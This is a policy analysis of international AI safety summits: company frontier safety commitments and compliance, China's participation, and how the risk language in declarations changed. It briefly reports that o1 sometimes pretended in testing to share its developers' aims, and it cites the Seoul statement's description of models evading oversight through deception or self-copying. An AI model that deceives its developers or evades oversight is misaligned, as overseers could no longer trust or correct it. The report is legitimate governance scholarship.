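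The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 are the most detailed promise companies have made at any summit. Sixteen organisations initially accepted them. Ten were North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere. The others were Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government added further names on 7 February 2025. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which technology companies made on 22 May, is a separate text about their role in building an AI industry and supporting social progress.

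Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a company's own policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy, gives the full text, which has eight clauses:

- **I. Assess the risks.** Companies examine a model across its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider results from outside testers.
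- **II. Set thresholds.** They define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They explain how they chose it, give examples, and check how close each model comes.
- **III. Plan the safeguards.** They set out how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model.
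- **IV. Decide what happens at the threshold.** They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below it. In the extreme case, they do not develop or release the model at all.
- **V. Improve the methods.** They keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and take account of new science and standards.
- **VI. Make somebody responsible.** They assign roles and resources inside the company and keep reviewing them.
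- **VII. Be open.** They publish how they carry out the first six clauses, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including their home governments.
- **VIII. Explain the role of outsiders.** They state how governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in checking the risks and the framework, if they do.

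Clauses II and IV matter most because together they amount to a promise to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Governments may advise on thresholds "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the text. A company can also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

Clause VII improves transparency, but it also affects which governments see the evidence. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the US government could receive the confidential details from most of the leading developers, while Kenya or Switzerland would have to rely on what the companies publish.

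### Which companies met the Paris deadline?

The French hosts did not publish a scorecard when the deadline arrived on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a small American watchdog, released one nine days later. The group checked whether each of the original sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and graded the results. Ten had not, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. Using the same tracker, the ITU reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short.

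"In full" is a generous description, because a company could address every part of the promise and still do it badly. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its grades are the judgement of one organisation that campaigns for stricter standards. Other sources broadly agree on whether each document exists, which is easier to establish.

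By December 2025 four more companies had signed, for a total of twenty, and twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names most of the rest. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither had a framework for severe risks. METR also recorded which elements each published framework contained. Setting those records beside clauses II and IV gives this picture:

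| In the company's framework, December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, and conditions for halting both development and release | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Capability thresholds, and conditions for halting only one of the two | Amazon, Magic, xAI |
| No capability thresholds, but conditions for halting one of the two | Naver, Nvidia |
| None of these | Cohere |
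| No published framework for severe risks | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Only six of the twenty signatories had everything in the first row. Those six included the three developers that most people would have put at the frontier, so the gaps matter less than the low count would imply. A company that builds no frontier models has little to put in such a document, though this excuses IBM more than Mistral or Zhipu.

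The thresholds that did exist were hard to compare. For biological weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan. If a new model helps novices a good deal but five rival models already give the same help, it could cross OpenAI's threshold, because none of those models existed in 2021, and stay below Meta's, because it adds nothing unique. The two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

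*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition, and it was often unclear who could veto a release.

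Stelling and colleagues admit that industries with decades of accidents behind them set a demanding standard. They also scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with careful staff and a thin document would do badly. But they calculated that a company adopting its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore cannot be blamed on immature science, since some competitor had already made the stronger promise.

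### Compliance in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, reports that five had signed and published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed but still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. The index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but this is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

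According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises in their published frameworks to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, and later reached version 3.4. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

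The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach, so a weaker framework is not automatically a broken promise. A pause that depends on competitors is harder to defend, because Clause IV commits a company not to develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold, and makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Companies can reply that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. This supports a rule that binds every developer, which voluntary commitments cannot provide. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI and will probably judge such changes severely, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the documents.

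Some of the promise has become law. Velasco and colleagues wrote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the Seoul commitments. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Mistral has signed, so it may have to give the AI Office a framework that it has not published. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation when the framework is vague.

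These laws apply to companies that do business in Europe or California. They don't help the other governments that witnessed the promise in Seoul, and no later summit has given those governments a way to enforce it.

### The New Delhi pledges

India obtained a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February 2026. *The Big Picture*, by the American consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They voluntarily promised to strengthen tests of how AI systems perform across languages and cultures, and to improve the understanding of how people use AI in practice so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other matters.

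Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which is true only in a broad sense. Neither commits a company to defining an intolerable risk or holding back a model. Both could still produce useful evidence. Companies know far better than any statistics office what people do with their models, and the language tests would address part of the complaint from the Global South. However, the firms that missed the Paris deadline got an easier promise to sign, and nobody in New Delhi had to account for the earlier promise.

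### Civil society at the edge

Critics of the summits say that companies gain influence from them while campaigners, academics and the people AI affects have little say. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but seldom let it shape the agenda or the decisions. The Bletchley organisers admitted few such groups. The Paris organisers gave them seats on a steering committee and working groups, with mixed results, but restricted their access to the main summit. In New Delhi, civil society could not attend on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. A widely remembered photograph from that week shows Modi holding hands with the heads of AI companies, most of them American and all of them men.

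The organisers have a reasonable answer on access. The British list had 46 academic and civil society bodies, more than the number of companies, and some of them joined the second-day session with the company chiefs. Many were universities or research institutes, but they also included critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Clifford's reason for keeping numbers down applied to everyone. India went much further. It set up working groups and expert groups, approved earlier events run by outside organisations, put civil society sessions on the main programme and opened the summit to the public. Hickok and colleagues helped run one of those earlier events, which brought together more than 400 people, and they credit the Indian government for the space it created.

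They complain that the government granted this space and could withdraw it, as it did for the prime minister's speech. In *From Delhi to Geneva*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition to which two of them belong, asks the next hosts for open consultations on a published timetable, a part in drafting the outcomes, and help with visas and travel. It also wants organisers to explain how they used each contribution and to review old promises before collecting new ones. Some of this would slow a summit down. If 400 organisations help to draft a declaration, Victor's problem returns in a different form, and governments may do the real bargaining elsewhere.

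A review of old promises would require much less, and the Seoul commitments are a good reason to have one. Almost everything the public knows about compliance comes from non-profit groups: The Midas Project, METR, the Future of Life Institute, and SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. These groups did not need to join the leaders' meeting to do this work, but they had no official access to the companies' confidential records, and no host was obliged to present their findings to the ministers who had welcomed the commitments.

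## Was China shut out of the sensitive sessions?

China was the most disputed guest at Bletchley Park. It joined the general discussion of frontier risks and signed the declaration, but it was not at the session the next day where Sunak, ten allied governments and bodies, and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models. A Chinese vice-minister probably attended a different meeting that day, which the first press reports missed.

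### The invitation

Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him shortly before the summit asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" by it and thought that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She believed Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She also pointed out that Oliver Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, had ordered the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks in 2020, as quoted in Telecoms.com's *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

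Sunak replied that there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He also had a more practical reason to invite China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that several leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, were staying away, and that a Chinese delegation would make the meeting look more important.

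For a while it was unclear whether China would come. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, and Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Partial attendance seems to have been under discussion by mid-September, when China Daily attacked the idea in the headline of *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

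### Who sat in which room at Bletchley Park

Nobody disputes that China took part in the Bletchley summit. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November, sharing the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. His delegation then took part in discussions on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023). China signed the Bletchley Declaration the same day as Wu's speech.

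Reuters reported on 2 November that the day's talks had gone ahead without Chinese representatives. The next day, the Chinese science ministry told the agency that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. He had not appeared in the official handshakes or group photograph, and Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* placed Wu at the leaders' meeting in its headline, but the ministry had said only that he attended a ministerial one. The ministry referred further questions to the British hosts, who declined to comment on individual countries.

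The two accounts are consistent with each other and with the UK government's published records if Wu was in Michelle Donelan's meeting and not in Sunak's. The government had announced two weeks earlier that Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps" while Sunak met his small group. Its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the second day's roundtables, shows that she chaired a discussion of future collaboration, where participants talked about deepfakes in elections and wanted countries to nominate experts to advise on the planned scientific report. The government's chair's summary records that the countries attending agreed on 2 November to support that report, while only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan.

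| Session | Participants | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November: opening plenary | All delegations | Wu spoke |
| 1 November: roundtables on risks and responses | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Delegation took part |
| 2 November: Sunak's sessions on priorities and testing | Leaders and deputies from allied governments, the EU and the UN; later also companies and civil society | Not listed, and not in the photograph |
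| 2 November: Donelan's parallel meeting | Ministers from other countries | Wu probably present |

The last entry is an inference. The roundtable summaries name only the chairs, so the only evidence that Wu attended is his ministry's statement. Still, the ministry had little reason to invent a meeting that other delegations could have denied the same afternoon. Britain could have settled the question by confirming that there were two meetings and who attended each.

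### Why China was not in Sunak's session

Dowden gave the plainest explanation on 1 November, before the session, when he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters mentioned other possibilities. Britain may have wanted to present a united front, and China did not back the testing agreement. Diplomatic protocol may also have been a factor, because Wu was junior to the other participants.

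Protocol explains at most part of China's absence. eNCA, a South African broadcaster, lists the American vice-president, the Italian prime minister, the head of the European Commission and the UN secretary-general at the session, and a vice-minister would have been out of place among them. But leaders' deputies also attended, and Dowden would not have needed to mention like-mindedness if rank had been the only obstacle.

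It is harder to tell whether China refused the testing plan or never had the chance to join it. Reuters wrote that the Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the proposal, which suggests that China refused. But when a journalist asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he didn't dispute that he had left China out. He defended having China at part of the summit, and said Britain's approach was to work with Beijing where it could and guard against the risks. His answer and Dowden's remark the day before suggest that Britain had planned the exclusion. Britain might also have asked Beijing informally beforehand and been turned down, in which case both accounts would be true.

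The session's subject was sensitive, but participants probably disclosed little that was secret. Company executives and civil society representatives were in the room, and Britain published the outcome the same day. Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute only a week earlier, and its first task was to build a process for testing models, so it had no body of results to protect.

China missed out on a place in the group that would share results later. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that session, governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" and to pass on test results only where they could do so safely and securely. China clearly had the capabilities, but the British government did not consider its interests aligned.

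### Seoul: present but not signing

The South Korean and British hosts of the next summit kept the division, and only the governments that had backed the testing statement joined the leaders' session. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) refers back to the "Bletchley Leaders' Session". According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

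China is missing from two Seoul texts for different reasons. It was not invited to the session where leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration, but it attended the ministers' session the next day and is still absent from their statement. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, treats China's absence from the Declaration as a sign of how hard it was to keep China committed. The ministers' statement is better evidence of Chinese reluctance, because China was present when it was agreed.

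The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* confirms that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the safety discussions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) also lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. Yet China is not among the signatories of the ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. Every other government on the UK government's published list of participants signed it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that Chinese representatives also signed, but the official list of signatories contradicts this.

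China's failure to sign the ministers' promise to develop shared risk thresholds matters more than its absence from the sensitive talks at Bletchley Park, because the promise was a first step towards an agreed judgment of the risks. The hosts had not shut China out, and it could have signed. The British announcement doesn't include a reason, so China may have objected to something else in the text.

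China also stayed outside the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists nine countries and the EU as its initial members. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings and that the reasons for China's formal absence are unclear. China may have been absent partly because it had no obvious body to send. It now has one, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's origins.

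### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France made more effort to involve China than earlier hosts had. President Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in May 2024 that confirmed Chinese participation in the Paris summit, and Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot visited Beijing that November. Dennis and colleagues thought such early contact was necessary because China's bureaucracy needs more time to prepare than most.

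It seems to have worked. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who ranked far above Wu, and it signed the summit's statement. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the statement had 61 signatories. In a reversal from Seoul, the United States and Britain, which had helped to keep China out of the leaders' session there, declined to sign.

Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found China "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and India and China are strategic rivals, so either the calendar or politics could explain the thin attendance. China endorsed the declaration anyway. Governments can evidently agree on wording with a country that barely attends, which suggests that the wording requires little of them. Testing models together would require more participation.

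Neither the Swiss organisers nor Beijing appears to have announced what role China will have at the Geneva summit. France's experience suggests the Swiss would benefit from settling this early, including who can attend which sessions.

### The case for leaving China out

Security is the most obvious reason for excluding China. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers write realistic attack tasks, look for ways around the model's safeguards and record what worked. A complete record of such a test is partly a set of instructions for an attack. It would also show a rival which techniques get the most out of a model and which weaknesses its developer hasn't fixed. Britain and its allies had reason to be cautious, having blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide series of break-ins through Microsoft's email software in 2021. *How the UK Should Engage China at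 AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) supports Britain's decision to invite China, but still calls for officials to check that technical exchanges don't end up improving Chinese AI.

This is a good reason to keep test details within a small group, but a poor one for excluding a minister from a discussion whose conclusions the host publishes the same evening.

Supporters of exclusion can also argue that allies agree faster. The eleven participants in Sunak's testing plan signed a statement of intent on cooperation between their institutes within seven months, and most of them were members of a working network six months later. China would have added only one more participant, so the difficulty was distrust rather than size. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, told the network's first meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules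 of the road", TIME reported. Given such views in Washington, the United States might have refused to take part if China had been a member, and the network would then have lacked the government closest to most of the leading developers.

A third objection is that Beijing uses safety talks to attack American export controls. Wu told the opening session at Bletchley Park that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to the chip restrictions. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers. Drexel said American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as the climate and space debris.

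Events after the Paris summit give some support to this. Lokmat Times reported that, in the week of the summit, a Chinese envoy cited the summit's statement on AI for everyone in a dispute over other countries' restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and called for a non-discriminatory environment for AI development.

But the complaint about chips didn't stop China from signing the Bletchley Declaration a few hours after Wu's speech. China is also not the only government that brings its commercial interests to a summit, and excluding every government that does so would leave very few participants. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House official, presented America as the only AI superpower "willing and able to truly empower partner nations" and offered them American infrastructure.

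Truss's point about broken promises has less force here than it would for a treaty, because the summit declarations contain almost no commitments a government could break. Her objection would become serious if governments agreed to hold back dangerous models, since each would then need a way to check that the others were complying.

### What exclusion costs

The allies cannot produce a shared assessment of frontier risks by themselves if another country builds comparable systems. If the members of the institutes' network agreed that a capability was too dangerous to release, and their companies complied, a Chinese developer whose government took no part in the reasoning could still release a model with it. Nobody gets a chance to persuade the people who will make that decision unless Beijing is invited, though an invitation would not guarantee a different decision.

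In 2023 this drawback was easy to ignore. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, even in Chinese, but that this could soon change. A year later, in the same week that the institutes' network first met, DeepSeek announced a model that TIME described as probably the first to rival OpenAI's best reasoning model.

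Dennis and colleagues write that the summits are the only international forum on AI, apart from the UN, where China considers itself a founding member. China is sometimes invited to meetings of the G7 and the OECD, but it does not regard these Western-led bodies as legitimate places to settle global rules. The summits are therefore one of the few places where Chinese officials would discuss an assessment they had helped to write. A host could lose this advantage by inviting China to only half the meeting, and the Americans and Europeans would have few alternatives.

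The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that the network would deepen the division of the world into camps. In *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (roughly "Outlook for the conference of the international network of AI safety institutes", 2024), a preview of the network's first meeting, it predicted that a "core circle" of Western states would share technology freely while an "outer circle" faced stricter checks. Western test standards would then act as a technical barrier, and countries outside the group would have to choose between its rules and their own development.

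China now leads an AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories. None of them is a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). China would probably have built something like this even if Sunak had included it in the leaders' sessions at Bletchley. Xi had already introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before that summit and one day after the new American chip controls. But exclusion gives China an argument to use with the more than 150 governments that were also missing from those sessions.

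### What Chinese experts and officials want

The Tsinghua paper warns about camps, but it first lists the network's benefits, including common testing standards, lower compliance costs for companies and more efficient use of experts and equipment. It also criticises "involution" in AI governance, a Chinese expression for putting in more and more effort without results. Governments compete to hold summits and issue symbolic statements, but few put the resulting policies into practice. The researchers were writing about a meeting in the United States, but a new organisation in Shanghai could have the same problem.

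Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. A week before Bletchley Park, Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and several Chinese colleagues helped write a paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel found this surprising, since Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and suspected that the scientists had cleared it with officials first. If so, officials may have shared the concern, or they may have seen safety talks as a way to gain time for Chinese developers to catch up.

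Singer thinks the concern is genuine. He points out that Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, have both called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI. In 2024 the Communist Party's long-term plan for the economy and society linked the oversight of AI safety to national security, and so did a study guide that Xi helped to edit. These documents are fairly strong evidence that the leadership takes the subject seriously, because the party wrote them mainly for its own officials, not foreign diplomats. They are much weaker evidence of what China would accept in an international agreement. One small test of that was the ministers' statement in Seoul, which China did not sign.

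### Sharing the evidence and protecting the details

Hosts could include China without admitting it to everything by sharing general evidence with every government and keeping sensitive details in a smaller group. General evidence would include the kinds of harm that models can cause, the overall results of tests and the types of safeguard that have failed. The sensitive details would be the attack tasks, the prompts that defeat a safeguard, unfixed weaknesses and anything close to real weapons work.

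At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Britain roughly separated the scientific work from the testing of models, though it never described the arrangement that way. Every country there, including China, supported the scientific report, but only a smaller group, without China, joined the testing plan.

The Tsinghua paper shows how readily general evidence can spread between countries. It reports that OpenAI's o1 model posed a "medium" risk of helping people plan biological threats and had sometimes pretended during testing to share its developers' aims. The paper's source was Singer's article, which was published in Washington only a month or so earlier and described OpenAI's published results. Researchers in Beijing therefore accepted an American company's findings about its own product without any government sharing secrets. This is a modest example of rivals agreeing on evidence, although the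 researchers are academics and do not speak for the Chinese state.

There are several proposals for going a little further. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from an American policy institute, suggests that the network could admit particular Chinese researchers, university centres and technical organisations as associates or observers, without admitting the Chinese government. Singer recommends three projects that Western and Chinese scientists had proposed together:

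- Safety authorities in different countries would have a way to convene in an emergency, and would agree on minimum preparations for one.
- Governments would adopt a framework to stop the development and release of models above a certain level of risk.
- Each country would pay for independent research on ways to verify developers' safety tests without spreading dangerous knowledge.

Singer considers all three unlikely to strengthen China's military capabilities or reveal Western ones. His view is most convincing for the emergency contacts, which need little more than names and procedures. The second project is much more ambitious than he suggests, because governments would first have to agree on what level of risk is too high.

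Robert Trager, an expert on international governance at Oxford, told Henshall that bad relations need not prevent this kind of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 during the Cold War. This suggests that rivals can be willing to cooperate, but AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector can measure and seal a store of uranium without learning how to build a bomb, whereas confirming a test of an AI model requires knowing how the testers ran it, which they often want to keep secret.

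The middle course therefore works well for agreeing on evidence but is harder to use for agreeing on measurements. If Britain tells China only that a model is dangerous, China has to trust Britain's judgement, and Britain would have the same problem if China did this.

British and Chinese testers could start with models that developers release openly. Each side could download the same model, run the same harmless tasks and compare results, without giving the other access to anything. Chinese companies release many such models, and Xi again praised open source in 2026. But the Asia Society also cites public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. If Beijing imposes them, the models that matter most for frontier risks would no longer be available for such comparisons.

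## What have governments agreed in writing about frontier risks?

Governments have endorsed five general declarations on AI at the four summits, two of them in Seoul. They wrote their strongest language on frontier risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 and at the ministers' meeting in Seoul six months later. Since then the number of signatories has roughly tripled, while references to catastrophic harm, loss of control and thresholds for severe risk have disappeared from the declarations.

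| Declaration | Endorsed by | Uses of "risk" | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Thresholds or tests | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | 18 | Both | Encourages tests; no thresholds | None |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | Neither | Cooperation between safety institutes; no thresholds | None |
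| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | Loss of control, and help with chemical or biological weapons | Plans for both | China attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | Neither | Neither | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Neither | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks; no thresholds | None |

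The word counts include compounds such as "risk-based". They are a crude measure, since the texts differ in length and style.

Sources differ on the number of signatories in Paris. The figure in the table comes from a list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The French president's office gave the press a version with 73 entries, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025). That version lists Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia and adds bodies such as UNESCO, a consumer organisation and the AI company Hugging Face. Climate Action reported 61 countries.

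### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

At Bletchley Park, governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted. They worded this cautiously, writing that risks "may" arise and that there is "potential" for harm. They said the developers of these models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to test their systems.

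In its chair's summary, the UK government described the result as "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Governments did agree on the wording, but it was loose enough to accommodate the disagreements that Ciaran Martin described.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific, naming two ways in which a model could pose a severe risk. It could give meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

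They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe without suitable safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They intended their safety institutes to share test datasets "as appropriate" and draw up testing guidelines together.

No other summit declaration comes as close to agreeing on how to measure and judge the risks. If the ministers had finished the work, governments that disagreed about biological weapons would at least have had to write down how much help from a model was too much. But the ministers called the proposals an "ambition", and nobody was responsible for producing them.

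The leaders had endorsed a much vaguer text the day before. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) refers to a "broad range of risks" without naming any severe risk. The leaders welcomed an annexed statement on safety science and noted the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so they may have left the details to others. Still, the eleven parties to the leaders' text were close partners, and they wrote less about frontier risks than the 28 parties to the ministers' text did.

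### How the Paris text lost its risk language

The word "risk" appears once in the Paris statement, where governments promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false and misleading content. They commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their own priorities were access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by then.

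A version of the text dated 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), already contained nothing about catastrophic harm or loss of control. That was four days before the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the leaders that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* records. The only substantive change after 7 February was to one sentence about other forums on AI governance. The EU's member states had unanimously approved the endorsement on 6 February, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

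American officials may have influenced the text earlier. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report from the first day of the summit. According to that report, the United States had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the commentary and co-wrote the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, was in Paris but does not claim to have seen the conditions himself.

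If the report is right, France met only one of the three conditions. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it refers to the UN several times and includes "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among its priorities. Leaving out existential risk was probably a small concession for the hosts, who had chosen a broad programme months earlier. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction. The organisers moved discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room, and outside groups presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

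The French hosts' own priorities therefore explain the missing language at least as well as American pressure does. That pressure may also have discouraged other governments from asking for the language back. Some people outside the negotiations did object. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, had criticised a leaked draft.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

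According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage the technology instead of strangling it.

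The speech explains the administration's general attitude, but not which parts of the statement it objected to. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Press Association story, mentions reports of American concerns about the wording. A second LBC article identifies the words as "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that many people attributed the refusal partly to the language on diversity and inclusivity. None of these accounts suggests that the United States refused because the statement was too alarming about frontier risks, and by then it contained almost nothing alarming.

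The British prime minister's office said that the statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A spokesman denied any connection with the American decision.

Ministers repeated this explanation for months without saying what they would have changed. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament in February that the government had agreed with much of the declaration, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April, a Liberal Democrat peer, Baroness Kramer, asked him which words Britain had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity,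 so Britain did not object to the word "sustainable" in general.

Four other Bletchley signatories (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign. Absence from the list does not prove refusal, since some countries may have had no one in Paris with the authority to sign.

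### Who signed in New Delhi?

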